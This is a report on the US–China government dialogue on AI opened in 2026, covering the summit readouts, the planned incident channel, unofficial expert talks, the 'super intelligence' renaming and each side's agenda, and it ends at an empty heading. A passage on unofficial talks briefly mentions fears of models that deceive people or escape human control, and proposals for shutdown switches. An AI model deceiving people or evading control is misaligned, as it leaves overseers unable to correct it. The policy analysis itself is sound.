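# The US–China government dialogue on AI that began in 2026

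## How the talks began

In September 2026 the United States and China opened a government dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel through which either could warn the other of a serious AI incident. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, while China calls them the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved both steps during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published very little about what they had agreed. The Chinese account describes the whole AI agreement in three sentences: the two countries will hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for incidents.

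Much of the concern behind the talks is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Last year's frontier model may no longer be one today. Companies increasingly run these models as AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using software and networks with little human direction. For example, a chatbot might explain how to repair a faulty server, while an agent could log in to the server, change the settings and restart the machine. If an agent goes wrong, it can do damage before anyone has read its output.

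In diplomacy, a readout is a government's published account of a meeting. Each side writes its own and chooses what to leave out, so two readouts of the same meeting often differ. Most of what outsiders know about the SI Dialogue comes from readouts and officials' remarks to the press.

The US and China matter more than any other countries in AI because their companies build nearly all of the frontier models. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) calls the two countries the world's leading AI powers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken about the talks more than any other American official, called them "the two A.I. superpowers" in a CNBC interview,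 though he also put the Chinese "substantially behind us" (quoted in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). An understanding between the two would cover most of the world's strongest models, whereas a rule that either country adopts alone would not apply to the other's developers.

### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials from the two countries had last held formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024.

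Bessent immediately gave the talks a purpose, telling CNBC, as Geopolitechs reported, that the two governments would work out a protocol of best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists or criminal gangs. Shortly before the September summit, the former US diplomat Kimmel wrote in *how trump and xi can do ai safety* that details were still scant and that there was no guarantee serious talks would go ahead at all.

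The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's visit began. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade with the United States, for the eighth round of trade consultations. They discussed AI as well as tariffs. The following Thursday, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, told reporters that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

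"First" in that statement means first within the trade consultations, since the Geneva talks came earlier. In what the leaders published a day or two later, both governments promised a "next exchange" on AI, which implies that they counted an earlier one, probably the New York meeting. The statement also shows that the talks began among officials who worked mainly on tariffs and were preparing for a summit.

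The spokesman mentioned AI in one sentence, after a list that ran from tariff cuts to new councils on trade and investment, and did not disclose what the two delegations had said about it. The American side and the press gave more detail. Economic officials discussed a channel for communicating AI concerns that Sunday, Euronews reported in *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Berkowitz of Axios wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel. The Hungarian outlet Infostart reported in *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) that in talks before the summit the two sides had considered notifying each other of AI incidents that reach the level of national security. So the incident channel, which became the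 summit's most concrete item, was under negotiation before the presidents met.

In May, Bessent first presented the dialogue as a way to keep dangerous tools from third parties. By September he was also working on how the two governments would deal with each other when something went wrong. The second task is more demanding for both, because a government that gives warning may have to admit a failure in one of its own companies or laboratories.

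### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The two presidents emphasized different things in public. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he added that China took the same position. Xi, speaking at the White House on 24 September, said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Khaleej Times reported both remarks in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The remarks conflict less than they seem to, because a president who wants no new restrictions can still agree to talk, and the published results commit neither country to restrict anything.

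The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) online at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on Friday 25 September. The fact sheet lists results for an American readership, and much of it concerns trade. The two governments had started operating a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which the leaders had chartered in Beijing in May. They had also reached consensus on more favourable tariffs for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. Work continued on American complaints about shortages of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The fact sheet also lists Chinese action against the makers of fentanyl ingredients, a shared position that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, and Trump's call for arms control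 negotiations among the United States, Russia and China. AI comes last in the text that Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), under a heading about making the world safer for Americans.

Beijing's account followed on Saturday 26 September. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives the full text in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight points, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The other points cover the character of the relationship, support for each other as hosts of two international summits, Iran and tolls on international waterways, the wartime alliance of the 1940s, and the trade arrangements. A closing paragraph adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two governments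 wrote the following on AI:

| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
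| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | Agreement to establish one for SI incidents | Agreement to establish one for AI incidents |
| Word for the technology | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the name, the wording is nearly identical, as it is in the sentences on the Second World War and the waterways. That is unlikely to be chance, so negotiators probably settled these lines together, and it seems fair to treat the points in both lists as the agreement. Claims that only one government made deserve less weight, such as Washington's report that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Beijing continued to write "AI" throughout.

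In September, both governments said they had agreed to establish the channel, but there was no sign that it was operating yet. Neither explained who would take part in the dialogue or how often it would meet. Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would then have to tell the other. Neither government mentioned non-state actors in what it wrote about AI, although Bessent had put them first in May.

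Chinese officials gave a few more details over the next few days. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the countries' AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That is closer to Bessent's aim in May than anything in the eight points. On Monday 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent said that future sessions might cover subjects including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber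 and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an early Associated Press report on the summit, found no major breakthroughs and described China's one-page readout as light on details. It also cited Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management might make the calmer relations between the two presidents last. This was a reasonable hope for talks that did not yet have a published agenda.

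The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reported the start of the dialogue in its newsletter of 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, wrote that the summit took place in a month when world leaders had already discussed AI at the United Nations General Assembly. In the same issue, they reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. The companies had evidently faced a problem similar to the two governments', which was how to let a competitor look closely enough to be reassured.

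### Bessent's speech and the promised exchange

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in New York, at the gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contacts between the two countries. Much of his prepared text, which the Treasury released, concerned trade. Its main message was that the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple", meaning to reduce dangerous dependence on China without cutting economic ties. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) also reports his boast that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year. Trump had visited Beijing in May, Xi had visited Washington in September, and two more meetings were due before the year ended.

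In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had established the dialogue "at President Trump's direction". He said its aims were to guard against risks that both countries share and to prevent a misunderstanding between their two systems. He then went further than either government had in September. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

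This was an American expectation, and nothing in China's eight points commits Beijing to it, but it was the most specific work either government had proposed for the dialogue by then. An administration wary of new rules might accept it because comparing testing methods does not oblige anyone to test. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and exchanging methods would not reduce that lead unless the methods revealed something about the models. Bessent said the two countries would go on competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Nearly seven weeks after the summit, he still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

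He also said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. His remark is relevant because neither government's September text had specified who would take part in the "next exchange", and reporters interpreted the phrase differently. The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), took it to mean the leaders' own meeting in November. The Associated Press described a dialogue specifically on AI, due that month. Yeni Şafak called the November talks "inaugural", which is hard to reconcile with the word "next" in both official texts and with the Chinese commerce ministry's account of New York.

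The two governments kept their promise in Shenzhen if the leaders' meeting there counts. If they meant a session of officials, they needed a further meeting, and these reports, all published before the Shenzhen meeting, give no date, place or delegation for one. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the exchange of testing practices as still to come, so the detailed part of the dialogue had probably not begun by then.

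Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026.

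As of 5 December, the presidents had yet to hold their fourth meeting of the year. It should take place at the summit of the G20, a forum of large economies, which the United States hosts on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Miami. In September both governments wrote that each leader intended to attend the summit the other was hosting, and Trump has since attended China's in Shenzhen.

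## What kind of talks these are

A government dialogue is a series of meetings at which officials from two countries share their views on a subject and what they are doing about it. It can go well without producing any text. In a negotiation, officials bargain over the wording of an agreement, and they fail if they cannot settle on one. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates duties under international law. Governments also make political promises, which they announce in public but no court can enforce. During Xi's state visit in 2015, for example, the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to give their own companies an advantage. Whether a theft broke the promise depended on the government's intent, which neither country trusted the other to judge. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable.

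The SI Dialogue's only stated task is to exchange views. Neither government has to test or share a model, slow its companies down or change a law. As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to a country it was beating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel, however, does require negotiation, because two governments cannot set up a line without agreeing on who answers it and when to use it. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the idea came from the American side. Until officials work out the terms, neither government has a duty to warn the other of anything.

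### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts (Xu and Sun 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). The SI Dialogue is Track 1, but some of its sessions could become Track 1.5 if the governments invited scientists or company staff. Kimmel suggested that Washington at least ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it had for the Board of Trade.

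Only officials can commit a government, but people in Track 2 can suggest an idea without anyone mistaking it for an offer. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in such meetings, reports that American experts there proposed that both countries build a shutdown switch into their most advanced systems. It also says the two groups meant different things by "AI safety". The Chinese participants mostly talked about existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. The Americans talked about catastrophes, and about models that might learn to deceive people or slip out of their control. A misunderstanding like this does much less harm if it is discovered at a Track 2 workshop than at a meeting of ministers.

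Unofficial (Track 2) meetings continued while the official ones lapsed. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West, made by Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western specialists in AI safety. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) predicted that the most productive talks on AI and military security would stay in Track 2, where experts had clarified terms, reviewed past cases and simulated crises. However, Xu and Sun pointed out that most participants in the Track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, and few from science or industry.

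Success in Track 2 is also a poor guide to what governments will do. Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The veterans of government talks under Obama, Trump and Biden gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, who may know the technology better but have seen fewer dialogues fail, were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

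### The Geneva round of 2024

The only earlier official round of talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to it the previous November. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies behind the new talks, the council sent its senior director for technology and national security, and the department sent its acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry gave the lead to its department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs notes that this was unusual because other officials normally handle technical negotiations on AI governance. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator had supporting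 roles.

The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the limits on chip exports, and proposed joint research projects instead. They also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse. Each side published its own readout, and there was no joint statement or shared project. In their readout, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive". In diplomacy, "candid" usually means that the two sides disagreed.

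Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting for this. The link is uncertain because, according to Kimmel, the two governments also had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. That narrower effort may have contributed more to the understanding than a single day of complaints in Geneva.

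Both governments had signalled that they wanted to keep talking, but no second round followed. Geopolitechs, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting, reports that many on the American side were dissatisfied. Some complained in private that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models. A few months later the United States organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks, and the two governments argued about chips instead.

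Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the channel, so when Biden's people left, no institution had the technical skill and authority to keep it going. This may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to separate from the simpler one that the new president did not want the talks. Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. Geopolitechs attributes much of the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model with an alarming ability to find and exploit software flaws. Official talks resumed within months, although neither government had solved its staffing problem. Political will therefore seems to have mattered more than staff in restarting them, though staff may matter more once the talks turn to details.

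### The Treasury and the trade consultations

The new talks grew out of a tariff war. By the spring of 2025 the United States had raised duties on many Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised duties on American goods to 125%. That May, negotiators met in Geneva for talks unrelated to the 2024 AI round. They cut both rates by 115 percentage points for 90 days and agreed to keep meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named Vice-Premier He Lifeng as China's representative and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the American representatives. Bessent said the two countries now had "a mechanism to avoid escalation like we had before", according to The National's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees 'big, beautiful' economic rebalancing with China* (2025). In September 2026 the same officials took up AI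 as part of these consultations. Quartz, citing Reuters, had reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side.

One advantage is the negotiators' access to the presidents. Trump personally assigned Bessent the trade negotiations. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, which places him far above the foreign ministry department that led the Chinese side in 2024. Proposals can therefore move quickly. Bessent described the American proposal for a notification mechanism on a Sunday, and by the end of that week both presidents had agreed to an incident channel.

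The trade officials also meet regularly. September's meeting was their eighth round, and the Board of Trade and Board of Investment give them further reasons to meet. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang argues that such routines may not create trust but can discourage "surprise attacks" on the truce. There was a modest test of this on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The presidents still met three days later. The following week, officials held two days of farm trade talks in Beijing, the first of a new working group, as News' *China,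 US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. The AI talks of 2024 had no such routine of other meetings to help them survive a dispute.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the same officials can trade a concession in one field for a concession in another. Beijing might offer to report AI incidents in return for chip licences. Washington might stop pressing Beijing to test models in order to secure farm purchases or extend the trade truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027. CBS News reported that the presidents approved the AI dialogue and a two-month extension of the truce at the same summit. This does not prove that anyone has traded safety for tariffs, and no such deal has come to light.

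Greer said after the New York talks that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Keeping the subjects apart is sensible, but it depends on the self-discipline of the people who deal with both. Before the summit, Kimmel had advised leaving export controls in the economic channels so that they would not crowd out the safety talks. Now that the safety talks are also in an economic channel, only the agenda separates the two. Trump has also let the timing of summits influence how hard he presses China on technology. When reporters asked in November about divisions in his administration over this, he replied that you would not want to insult China just before you get there.

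The Treasury's position on concessions is mixed. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, thinks the department is slower than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment. Yet in November Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict certain Nvidia chips. In May he told CNBC that approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China was a question for Commerce, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent leads the American delegation, but he cannot on his own authority settle China's main complaint from 2024, which was about chips.

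Bessent's position is even stranger on military questions. The Treasury does not command any forces, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he was the one who told CNBC about the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military operations. It is not obvious whether the incident channel or the militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication would apply if an AI system caused an incident at sea or in the air.

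### Who knows the models and who has power over them

Asia Society's central idea is the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people with power know much less about frontier models than the experts on testing them, who have little power. The table shows how this applies to the bodies that matter most to the talks.

| Body | Knowledge of frontier models | Relevant power |
|---|---|---|
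| **United States** | | |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of model testers | Can recommend, but cannot stop a release |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department | Has tested Anthropic's models in secret for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | Advises on safeguards, but does not control releases |
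| National Security Agency | Strong in AI and in cyber operations | Great influence within government, but no licensing power |
| Treasury | Small staff and little background in AI | Leads the talks with China |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Assesses services mainly for content and data security | Clears generative AI services for public use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | Study and test the risks of advanced models | No formal negotiating authority |
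| Foreign ministry | Relies on outside experts | Represents China abroad, but cannot direct the other agencies |
| Commerce ministry | Not a testing body | Controls exports and takes part in the trade talks |

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has only voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. The center is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month created a secret process for assessing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. It covers mostly cyber risks, which leaves out much of what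 the two countries might want to discuss.

China divides responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang is in charge of science and technology, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing is in charge of industry, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees internet regulation. He Lifeng can take a message to Xi, but he cannot simply instruct Ding's or Cai's agencies to act on it. The armed forces follow AI through their own channels.

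Neither government has yet given one body both the job of judging whether a model is dangerous and the power to act on that judgment. Both can block models, but they use powers built to control exports and online content. Asia Society overstates the gap a little when it calls American powers over frontier models basically non-existent, because its own account describes the Commerce Department using export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market if its developer fails to register it or pass a security assessment.

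This affects Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models before release. CAISI would be the natural US participant, but it has no obvious Chinese counterpart. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025. CAISI also publishes assessments of Chinese models, which makes its participation awkward. When Chinese researchers say they need access to a system to judge its safety, US officials can easily take this as a request for American technology.

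Bessent and He Lifeng do not need to understand model testing if they can appoint and back people who do. Asia Society expects a similar arrangement to develop over a year or two, with political officials overseeing meetings between expert bodies. It says that including Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, in the Chinese team would indicate how Beijing means to approach the talks. Without such experts, the delegations could probably agree on how to notify each other of an incident but would have trouble judging whether a particular failure was serious.

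### The suspension of 2022

In August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China responded by suspending several military and law enforcement dialogues and climate talks. Kimmel also lists earlier crises that led to major pullbacks, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001.

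The climate talks are the most worrying precedent for AI. Beijing suspended them over Taiwan, even though climate change had nothing to do with Taiwan and threatened both countries. It may even have chosen them because Washington valued them. Geopolitechs compared China's approach to the 2024 AI round with its approach to the old climate dialogues, which served partly to support cooperation in the wider relationship. If China still sees AI talks that way, it can suspend them to show displeasure about something else. Members of Congress also decide their own travel, so an administration that wants the talks to continue cannot always prevent a trip that leads Beijing to halt them.

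The new talks have some protection that the climate talks lacked. The same officials lead both the AI talks and the tariff negotiations, and China wants those tariffs lowered. Kimmel's account of the 2022 suspension mentions no economic talks, which suggests that Beijing may be more reluctant to suspend those, though it does not prove that Beijing spared them on purpose. The presidents have also endorsed the AI dialogue at a time when both want to show that relations are stable.

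But China would not have to suspend the whole trade mechanism. He Lifeng could keep discussing soybeans with Bessent and leave AI off the agenda, at almost no economic cost. The events of November do not settle the matter either, because trade officials deal with disputes like the one over chips all the time. Taiwan is a more dangerous issue. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that on the day in May when Bessent announced the AI talks, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries. In September a White House review was still holding up a Taiwan arms package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If he approved the package, Beijing would have a reason to retaliate, and suspending the AI dialogue would be one of the responses that would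 harm China least.

Because AI is now part of the trade consultations, the AI talks could also end if the truce collapses in January, even if nobody has a complaint about AI. The 2024 round did not face this danger. On balance, the talks seem better protected than their predecessors against disputes over trade and technology, but hardly better against a crisis over Taiwan. They also depend heavily on a few people. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva channel did not survive the last change of president.

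## What "super intelligence" covers

Trump announced the new name on 22 September, the day before Xi arrived. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he called for the United States to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. His reasons were largely domestic. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

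After his talks with Xi, Trump wrote on social media that the Chinese president "seemed to like" the name. The White House then went further in its fact sheet of 25 September, reprinted by Tulsa Today, claiming that the two leaders had agreed to use the term for "the applicable emerging technologies".

When reporters asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that the parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus". The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version of the conversation.

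The ministry replied politely but treated the name as American. Eleven minutes earlier, Xinhua had published the eight points, in which the two sides "agree" on the dialogue and on the incident channel. The ministry did not use that verb for the name. Governments also do not need to seek consensus on something they have already settled. Perhaps Trump brought up the name, Xi did not object, and Trump took this for agreement. Some journalists, including Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, repeated the American version as fact. But Yeni Şafak reported that two days after the ministry's reply, its spokesman Guo Jiakun was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

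### Three meanings of the term

The US government had no official definition of super intelligence when the White House published the fact sheet. The word "applicable" implied that the name applied to only some technologies, but the fact sheet did not list them.

The definition came four days later, on 29 September, in an executive order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" on their websites and in their letters, reports and policy documents. The order takes the new term's meaning from the existing definition of AI in federal law, which covers any "machine-based system" that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Both chatbots and spam filters fit this description. Mondaq's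 *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal commentary, concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies the law covers. If the fact sheet used the term in the same way, the American and Chinese texts use different names for the same technologies.

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something much narrower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in a 1998 essay, and in similar terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect far more capable than humans in practically every field. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that AI companies' definitions vary but that the word typically refers to something hypothetical.

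The technology industry usually writes the term as one word and Trump's order writes it as two, but readers can't reliably tell the meanings apart by the spelling. The Chinese newspaper Global Times spelled the American term as one word in *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and The Straits Times did the same when it reported Bessent's November speech. The difference also disappears in Chinese translation, because Chinese is written without spaces between words.

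Because of this, Americans already mean different things by "super intelligence". On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI. As the White House uses the term, a ban on super intelligence would cover every chatbot and spam filter. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or was close to the "high bar" of superintelligence. Federal agencies have mostly complied with the order, but Giella found both terms on some of their websites. The State Department calls one of its programmes its main effort on super intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the same page.

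Super intelligence also has an intermediate meaning that covers only frontier models. Trump's order justifies the new name by describing abilities of "today's frontier systems" that simpler AI, such as a spam filter, lacks. It also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects those abilities, and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and the proposal does not seem to have been made public. Congress would have to pass any new legal definition, though Trump could change the one in his order himself.

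The history of the talks also supports this intermediate meaning. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the talks were expected to cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions from competition over AI. Bessent's November plan to compare ways of testing "advanced models" fits frontier models better than AI in general.

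### What each side wants to discuss

The dialogue is officially about "risks and benefits". Neither government has published an agenda, but their officials have named subjects one at a time in speeches and answers to reporters.

Bessent has named nearly all of the subjects on the American side. Before the New York meeting, he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Besides proposing the incident channel, he has since mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, non-state actors gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities, testing models before release, and keeping human judgment in command of the technology. All of these are risks or ways of reducing them.

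The Chinese list is broader and vaguer. In May, Guo said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Development matters to Beijing partly because its companies are behind. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. A safety measure that slowed both countries equally would still leave the United States ahead, so Chinese officials have reason to ask what any proposal would do to their industry.

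China also wants fairness, which Guo linked to the central role Beijing seeks for the United Nations. In a UN system, countries without frontier models would have a say in the rules. The two governments are closer on the risks, since Chinese leaders have also spoken of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

Neither government has publicly named a specific benefit it wants to discuss. Trump's order praises what AI can do for science and medicine, but does not propose working on either with China. The phrase "risks and benefits" suits both sides because American officials can emphasise the risks at home while Chinese officials emphasise development.

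### What the United States has ruled out

The most important exclusion is US control over chip exports. On 25 September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that in that week's trade talks the United States had taken "off the table" all the export controls "that are national security issues", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). This leaves China little room to negotiate, because Washington justifies its limits on advanced chips on security grounds. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that he did not expect a change in policy on sales to China of the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Washington allows there, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

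China did not mention chips in its eight points either. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution in Washington, found this "especially strange", because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden. Chan thinks Beijing left chips out because it has become more confident of making its own. The Korea Times cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's market for AI servers will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chan's explanation is plausible, but China has not said publicly that it accepts the exclusion of chips. Access to chips strongly affects how fast Chinese companies can improve their models, so by leaving it out, the United States has removed a large part of what China means by development.

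Washington has also set a limit on the talks. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. This directly contradicts China's position on the UN, but the talks could still continue, with Chinese officials calling them a step towards global governance and the Americans calling them a conversation between two countries. The disagreement would have practical consequences if Beijing asked to report the results to a UN body or to bring in other countries.

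Other subjects have been neither included nor ruled out. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up the use of AI in weapons, as well as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", and China called the charge groundless. American officials could easily present distillation as a risk, but Chinese officials would probably see that as another attempt to slow China down.

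### Three systems

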